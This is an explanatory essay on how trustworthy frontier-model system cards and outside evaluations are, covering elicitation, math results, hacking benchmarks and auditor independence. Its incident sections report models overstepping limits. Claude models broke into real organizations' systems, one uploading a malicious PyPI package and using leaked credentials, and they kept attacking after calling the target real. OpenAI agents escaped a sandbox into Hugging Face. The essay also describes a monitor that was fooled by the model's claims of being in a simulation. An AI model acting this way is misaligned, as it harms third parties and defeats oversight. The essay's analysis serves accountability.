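When a company releases a *frontier system*, a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, it usually publishes a *system card* describing how it tested the model and what it found. System cards cover dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and misbehaviour, such as ignoring limits on a task. Each card is also a vendor-run case study of a single product, and the developer normally holds most or all of the five powers over the study, from paying for it to deciding what to publish.

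### What the developer decides

Results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. OpenAI's system cards count a simulated network attack as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeded in 10% of attempts would pass such a test 81% of the time. This rule is cautious in a safety assessment, because an attacker may need only one success, but on a sales page it would make the model look more reliable than it is.

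When a developer promises extra safeguards for models that reach a certain score on its tests, it usually sets both that threshold and the number of attempts a model gets. If the threshold is completing half of the test attacks, the same model could be far above it with 16 attempts at each attack and far below it with one. The developer also writes the summary. If a model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, the developer could write that it "can take over a corporate network" or that it "fails in most attempts".

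A low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard, while a high score is hard to dismiss unless the model had seen the answers. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. A system card is therefore usually better evidence that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't.

A developer's interest can lie in either direction, as with Google's report that AI had not significantly sped up its research. A company may play down dangerous abilities so that it can release a model, or play them up to impress investors or governments. Some suspected Anthropic of exaggerating in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that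 outsiders could not evaluate the model.

### Results that anyone can check

Some claims about a model require no trust in its developer. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says, then another polynomial map can reverse the first. The counterexample is

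F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Readers can check by hand that the map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse.

The mathematician Terence Tao says the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on his blog What's new, 2026). For a map of this degree, as many as 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Alpöge's employer sells the model, but that has no bearing on whether the conjecture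 is false.

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture takes much more expertise to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, at most as *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means that doubling the number of points gives about 1% more than double the pairs. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes the main trick. Erdős had built his best arrangement from a square grid. The model generalized this by moving to ever richer number systems at a fixed scale, rather than taking ever larger pieces of a single, more complicated system, which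 is the obvious approach.

OpenAI recruited outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). Any specialist can read the argument, so readers don't have to take the word of reviewers OpenAI chose. A later project also translated the argument into 1.2 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

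People can disagree about how important the result is, so the vendor's choice of quotations does matter here. OpenAI's announcement (2026) quotes Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, giving a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof teaches mathematicians something new. It leaves out his next paragraph, where he says some in the field may be a little disappointed because the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

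### What a proof leaves unknown

A correct proof shows that a model solved a problem once, but not how often it solves similar problems. OpenAI says it tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many there were or what happened with the rest. One success would be a rate of 10% in a collection of ten and 0.2% in a collection of 500. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power. That is useful, but OpenAI picked this problem because the model had already solved it, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the models would solve the others.

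Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much humans helped. Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning rather than its original output, so readers have to trust the company that the model did the mathematics in one shot.

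Anthropic gave more detail about the human input to one of its mathematical results, on the Riemann zeta function. The employee involved mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude get past its initial doubts about making progress. These messages contained no mathematics, but a user who gave up at the first pessimistic answer would have got a different result.

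Tao raised these issues in a 2026 lecture, complaining that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom responded in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open, picking ones he considered important and difficult. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and no human guidance, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

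Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, with individual solutions costing between $47 and $1,384. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, and 63 problems remained open. A company promoting its model could truthfully announce that it had settled five notable open problems, one of them for $47, and omit the total cost and the failures. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts but proved two others only once in three attempts, so a single announced success could come from a problem the model solves consistently or from one it usually fails to solve.

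These rates probably understate mathematical ability because the model had to use Lean. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean, as the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance proof suggest. Even so, Epoch AI can report what share of a fixed list of problems the model solved and at what cost, information that is missing from announcements of a single breakthrough.

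### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could eventually check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, but not its comparisons with older models. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* summarizes the announcement of April 7, 2026, in which Anthropic said the model had found and exploited *zero-day* flaws, ones unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Once a maker has fixed such a flaw and published the details, other experts can confirm that it existed. Anthropic also claimed "a leap" in finding and exploiting flaws, but testing that claim requires the new model, older models and equal budgets.

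Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects good results reported by several of them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new classes of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said the model was better than earlier ones. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported doing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

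These reports resemble customer success stories, since Anthropic chose the partners and gave them free use of the model. The least enthusiastic report came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily audited software in the world, and other AI scanners had already examined it, so there may have been little left to find. The result is useful for judging whether the model improves on older tools, but it is a poor guide to how the model would perform on ordinary software.

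*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

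The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better.

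Independent testers' results also depend on which version they get. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that partners received in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which explains why some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In AISI's original report, Mythos Preview could not complete the second of its simulated attacks, which targeted industrial equipment. The April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

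Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to judge the claimed leap. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure *exploit development*, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The advance there looks real, and large gains on outside tests, including AISI's, also support that conclusion. But the review is less independent than it appears. Some scores come from the developers' own system cards, and one of the tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's. Epoch AI inferred a score of 100% on that test from Anthropic's remark that the model had exploited every flaw tested.

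The evidence is weaker for *vulnerability discovery*, or finding the flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so these organizations were also searching much harder. Suppose a company finds 5 flaws by spending $10,000 on an old model and 40 by spending $100,000 on a new one. The count rises eightfold, but the average cost per flaw also rises, from $2,000 to $2,500. Unless the company also tests the old model with the larger budget, it can't tell whether that model would have found 20 flaws or 45.

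The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This only partly undermines Anthropic's claim, because recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. The closest test to a direct comparison is Anthropic's own, in which models look for flaws that crash a program. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in discovery is unclear and probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Anthropic was therefore right about half of the leap it claimed, but the other half remains uncertain.

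### An investigation by the company itself

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the testing company Irregular had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. Some analysts suspected an ulterior motive even for this embarrassing admission. One, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, paraphrased the message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

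In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that revised its July account and added a fourth incident. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic now concedes that it relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for about 1% of its actions.

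The investigators also replayed part of the incident with stronger clues that the target was real. At one point, these clues raised the share of replays in which the model described the target as real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its actions reckless.

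Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether it was real. One of the company's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the system to find nothing wrong. These admissions undermine Anthropic's claim to test its models well, so they deserve considerable trust.

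More favourable findings need closer reading. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and reports that its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behave much better than Mythos 5, but the published results allow other comparisons.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the permitted environment in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
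| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the two newest models did more harm than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They look much safer mainly because Anthropic compares them with Mythos 5, its worst model on that test. The coding tasks show a clear improvement. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models in every simulation. But Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the permitted environment more often, and no released model carried out the attack in a third simulation. Readers can find these discrepancies because Anthropic published the figures for every model. Anthropic also warns that it designed the simulations to provoke bad behaviour and that the absolute rates may not apply elsewhere.

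Only the company can see most of the other evidence. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases of similar severity. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it missed. They also can't inspect the training data, the unreleased research model involved in one incident, or the internal signals that the investigators tried to interpret. Even the replays would be hard for them to repeat with the customer product, because its safeguards would probably block the attempt.

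Outsiders can confirm some of the events. PyPI and the affected organizations have their own reasons to keep records, and Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can judge whether the model ignored obvious evidence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Those testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so Irregular's mistake can't fully explain such behaviour.

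Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

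## How outside evaluators protect their independence

METR can investigate the Claude incidents only because Anthropic agreed to give it access. Most outside evaluators of frontier systems likewise need access to a company's models, records and staff, and the company usually wants a good result. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who pays them and what the public sees.

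In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to *embed* evaluators, which means letting outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can see far more than people who test a finished product over the internet, but they depend more on the company's goodwill.

### Nine routes of influence

A developer can influence an outside evaluation in several ways without asking anyone to change a result. Evaluators can guard against each of them, but every safeguard has a drawback.

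| Route | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | A third party assigns one | The evaluator may know less about the company's systems |
| Payment | Donations, public money or a common fund | Less money, or dependence on a different funder |
| Free computing | The evaluator buys its own | Fewer or smaller tests |
| Equity | A ban on shareholdings between evaluators and AI companies | Fewer qualified people, since many experts have worked for AI companies |
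| Confidentiality terms | Narrow terms, and a right to say what is missing | Companies may share less |
| Limited access | Access equal to that of senior staff | More risk of leaks |
| Short deadlines | A guaranteed minimum testing time | Later releases, or results that arrive after the release |
| Review before publication | The company may correct facts and request redactions, but not block the report | Disputes over what is sensitive |
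| The prospect of future access | A legal right to return | New legislation, and someone to enforce it |

The choice of evaluator can bias a result even if every evaluator is honest and nobody gets paid. Suppose five evaluators differ only in strictness, which is normally distributed. If a company reads their past reports and picks the most lenient evaluator, its choice will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations more lenient than the mean.

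An AI company that gives an evaluator free computing can stop supplying it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* therefore separates authority over a test's design from control of the computers, data and models needed to run it. It classifies a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits from an AI company as only partly so. Across twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. That finding follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests. The weakness is still real, because a team that cannot repeat its test on the next model cannot tell whether the developer has fixed a problem.

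Legal protection matters most for evaluators who work without a company's invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only for people who follow established best practices. That condition would stop a careless or malicious hacker from claiming to be an evaluator. It could also exclude a researcher with an unusual method, so it matters who defines those practices.

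### The terms four evaluators work under

Donors fund METR, which also accepts access and free tokens from the companies it assesses. In early 2026 it assessed risks at several of these companies together. METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw private information about how those companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the concessions that came with that access. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. But it removed some supporting details without noting each omission, and it contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It had also offered companies a "silent exit" from the pilot. METR says that its need for good working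 relationships influenced both this offer and its decisions about redactions.

Letting companies leave silently can distort the evidence, as Vals AI's withdrawal rule can, because the company with the worst results may leave without readers learning that it took part. METR may have had to allow this to get any company to join, and a pilot with silent exits was probably more useful than no pilot. Now that several companies have taken part publicly, there is less need to allow this in later assessments.

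Under METR's terms for its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This disclosure tells readers that evidence is missing, but they still can't examine it.

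Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

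METR disagreed with Anthropic even though the company had redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than any statement about its funding, though it doesn't show whether METR would also have published a much more damaging conclusion.

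Apollo Research studies *scheming*, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims, and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them and report publicly. A fixed claim is harder to reinterpret after a bad result. But a developer might make no claim about the risk that worries it most. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher. If it sold Watcher to a company it evaluated, it would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with that company.

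Epoch AI can test most models through the same paid service that any customer uses, so it doesn't need a developer's approval to publish a score. However, it can usually test only the released product. The dispute over its FrontierMath test arose because a developer had funded the test's development.

British taxpayers fund AISI, so it does not need income from the companies whose models it tests. It still has other conflicts of interest, because it can test unreleased models only if developers provide them, and the British government wants AI companies to invest in the country. AISI also belongs to an international network of government institutes that has written its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance aims to make evaluations more comparable, which would help readers notice an unusually lenient one.

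### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025, a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum wrote a common standard, AEF-1. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), its founding members include METR, RAND, Transluce and a Princeton University project, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. The standard sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent:

- The evaluator can put open-ended queries to the system and, ideally, examine its internal workings.
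- It has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- It has enough time for a thorough assessment.
- It controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.
- The developer has no organizational or financial control over it.
- It discloses potential conflicts of interest.

The first four conditions protect the quality of the evaluation as well as its independence. An evaluator with two days and a fixed list of questions may find nothing wrong only because it could not look properly.

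The conflict-of-interest rules are weaker. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the AEF-1 checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not about recent jobs or pending offers. One person on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures. A less careful evaluator could have completed the checklist without mentioning them, although AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts should arguably have covered them.

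Medical and scientific journals have long addressed this problem by asking about past interests. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could add a similar question with little extra work.

Another gap is that AEF-1 expressly prohibits control only by the company under evaluation, not by its rivals, though the evaluator must disclose a rival's shares. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor may have no influence. But a rival's stake could make an evaluator too harsh, just as the developer's own stake could make it too lenient. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines address a similar conflict by letting a panel member with ties to a competing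 drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned.

The effect of donations on independence is harder to judge. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members depend on a small circle of funders concerned with catastrophic risk, and that staff move between these groups and AI companies. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. A donor who owns AI shares might prefer reassuring results, while one who fears AI might prefer alarming ones. Neither preference shows that a particular report is wrong, but readers should give agreement among five evaluators less weight if the same foundation funds them all.

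The AI Evaluator Forum has since called for further protections in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories. The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also asks for funding that continues even after an unflattering report, and for several evaluators at each company, with freedom to publish their disagreements. Many signatories lead organizations that might do this work, so they stand to benefit from demand for it, although the letter's conditions would also restrict them.

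The letter would still allow temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, security and public safety. Those categories could cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, so a company can follow this rule and still withhold most of the important evidence from the public. A fixed expiry date for each redaction would at least let outsiders check the evaluator's reasoning later.

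### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

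Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

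Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigation. A company also has a legitimate interest in what its staff tell outsiders, because an evaluator may work with its competitors too.

Whoever is right, employees will tell METR less if they believe a badly judged message could get them fired, and METR may never learn what they left out. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the Claude incidents partly addresses this by letting employees share confidential information. Written permission of this kind is more useful than a general promise of openness because an employee can point to it later. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to allow candid private conversations with staff, but the section on retaliation protects only the evaluators, and employees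 need the same protection.

### Who should choose and pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making outside evaluation more like a financial audit. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between AI companies and auditors. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. These rules would be easier to enforce with public registers of auditors' interests and a ban on auditors holding direct financial stakes in the companies they audit.

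The proposal also defines four levels of assurance, so that a brief test and a long investigation would not both be called simply "audited". At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A separate body, modelled on the regulator of American auditors, could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that might perform such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain if governments adopt it.

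The field is small, and the people who best understand how to test a frontier model have often just left a company that builds one. A two-year cooling-off period would keep some of them out of evaluation work while the systems they know become obsolete. For now, a better rule might let them join an evaluator immediately but bar them from assessing their former employer and its direct rivals.

Kalkar and colleagues discuss independent verification organizations, which would be licensed to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They want to separate payment from evaluation by having companies pay through a fund without choosing their evaluator. Two of the four, including Rumman Chowdhury, its chief executive, also work for Humane Intelligence, so they too have an interest in how this market develops.

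They add that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluator examined. Otherwise, a company could get a model approved for drafting emails and then advertise that approval to employers who want to screen job applicants.

Others have proposed variations on the fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring the companies together and provide the initial funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would make a new clearinghouse responsible for accreditation and funding. An industry-run fund would be quicker to start, but its members share an interest in avoiding strict evaluations. A company could also stop contributing after a bad report unless the law required it to pay.

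There is good experimental evidence that auditors can report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The other factories received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might recheck their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

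The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Rechecking was easy, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. An AI evaluator's judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer is much harder to recheck, so a central fund might achieve less in AI unless it also pays for repeat evaluations.

### Lessons from financial audits and drug trials

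Financial auditing has had most of these safeguards for two decades. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a public board to inspect American auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The lead partner on a company's audit must step down from it after five years. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change the audit firm itself after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

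These rules removed some obvious conflicts and gave regulators a way to find poor work, but companies still pay the firms that audit them. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The audit firm EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade. Rotation limits how long an auditor can grow comfortable with a client, but a new auditor knows less about the business and may miss more in its first year. AI evaluators already have this problem because the models change so quickly. Using two evaluators with overlapping terms would preserve some knowledge but cost more.

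Medicine addressed the withholding of bad results with preregistration, which lets others notice if a trial's results never appear or its main outcome changes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register these trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other changes, including better standard treatment, may explain part of the fall. Since the government funded these trials, the finding suggests that registration restrains researchers as well as companies.

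Mandatory reporting has worked less well than intended. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 41% of the trials due to report had done so on time and 64% had reported at all. Regulators could impose large daily fines but had not yet done so. Industry sponsors complied more often than universities and other non-government sponsors, so commercial interest does not always predict who will withhold results.

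An AI developer could register an evaluation by recording the model version, the tests, the number of attempts and the threshold for concern before the evaluator begins. Registering every test that engineers run during training would be impractical, so the rule could cover only evaluations that the company intends to cite publicly or use to justify a release. The registry would also need to show evaluations that ended early, because otherwise they could still end without the public knowing.

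### What the law requires

European law mainly requires developers to test their own models. Article 55 of the AI Act covers evaluations by the providers of powerful general-purpose models, and Article 92 covers evaluations by the European AI Office and outside evaluators (*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, 2024). The AI Office can appoint independent experts for this work instead of leaving the choice to the developer. Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice are also expected to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

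The code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both sincerely claim to follow it while disagreeing about whether the evaluator should see the model's internal workings. The AI Office has also held a workshop on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report.

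Several American states passed laws in 2026, which Kalkar and colleagues summarize.

| State and law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, covering catastrophic risk |
| California, SB 813 | Lets organizations earn an official designation as verifiers, but doesn't require developers to use them |
| California, AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
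| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Creates a pilot in which the state can select up to five verifiers |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Lets a state commission study whether verifiers would be useful |

Of these laws, only the Illinois one requires developers to undergo an outside audit, and that requirement doesn't take effect for more than a year. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments, so a company can comply by disclosing that none did. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require an assessment every six months by organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

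Self-assessment is also the usual rule elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation. Of these, 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed an independent third party, and some offered a choice. The strongest requirements for independence came mainly from financial supervision and data protection rather than from laws written for AI.

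A legal duty to get an audit does not guarantee a good one. If companies can choose among accredited auditors, the most lenient auditor will tend to attract the most business. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### The case for developer-led testing

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. Their staff can examine a model during training, when it is still easy to change, and they know which internal signals to look for. Anthropic could replay its hacking incidents and scan hundreds of millions of transcripts partly because it already had the models and the data. An outside team would need weeks just to learn how the company's systems work.

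Companies can also act faster than outside evaluators. A company's engineers can start work on a dangerous flaw the day it is found, while an evaluator may still be negotiating a contract. Making every internal test wait for an outsider would probably make models less safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, useful for confirming claims and adding expertise "where appropriate". The Forum is an industry body with an obvious interest in letting companies decide when outside assessment is appropriate, but the division of labour is sensible.

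The case for secrecy is stronger for some tests than for others. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may produce instructions too dangerous to publish, and each additional person who sees them adds risk. But outside evaluators can also keep information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. It is easier to justify withholding the details of a hazardous test than withholding whether the model passed.

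When evaluators test a model through its developer's servers, the developer can see their questions and could use them to prepare the next model. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The hardware confirmed which code was running, and each side kept its own material hidden. The method reduces the need for trust, but AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process.

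Developers can also do most of the testing while outsiders check a random sample. Suppose a company reports 200 test results, of which 20 are wrong, and an evaluator reruns 20 chosen at random. If the tests give the same result each time they are run, the evaluator has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error while doing a tenth of the work. The company would not know in advance which results the evaluator would check, so it would have reason to take care with all of them. But rerunning tests cannot reveal a danger the company never tested for, so evaluators also need time and access to run their own.
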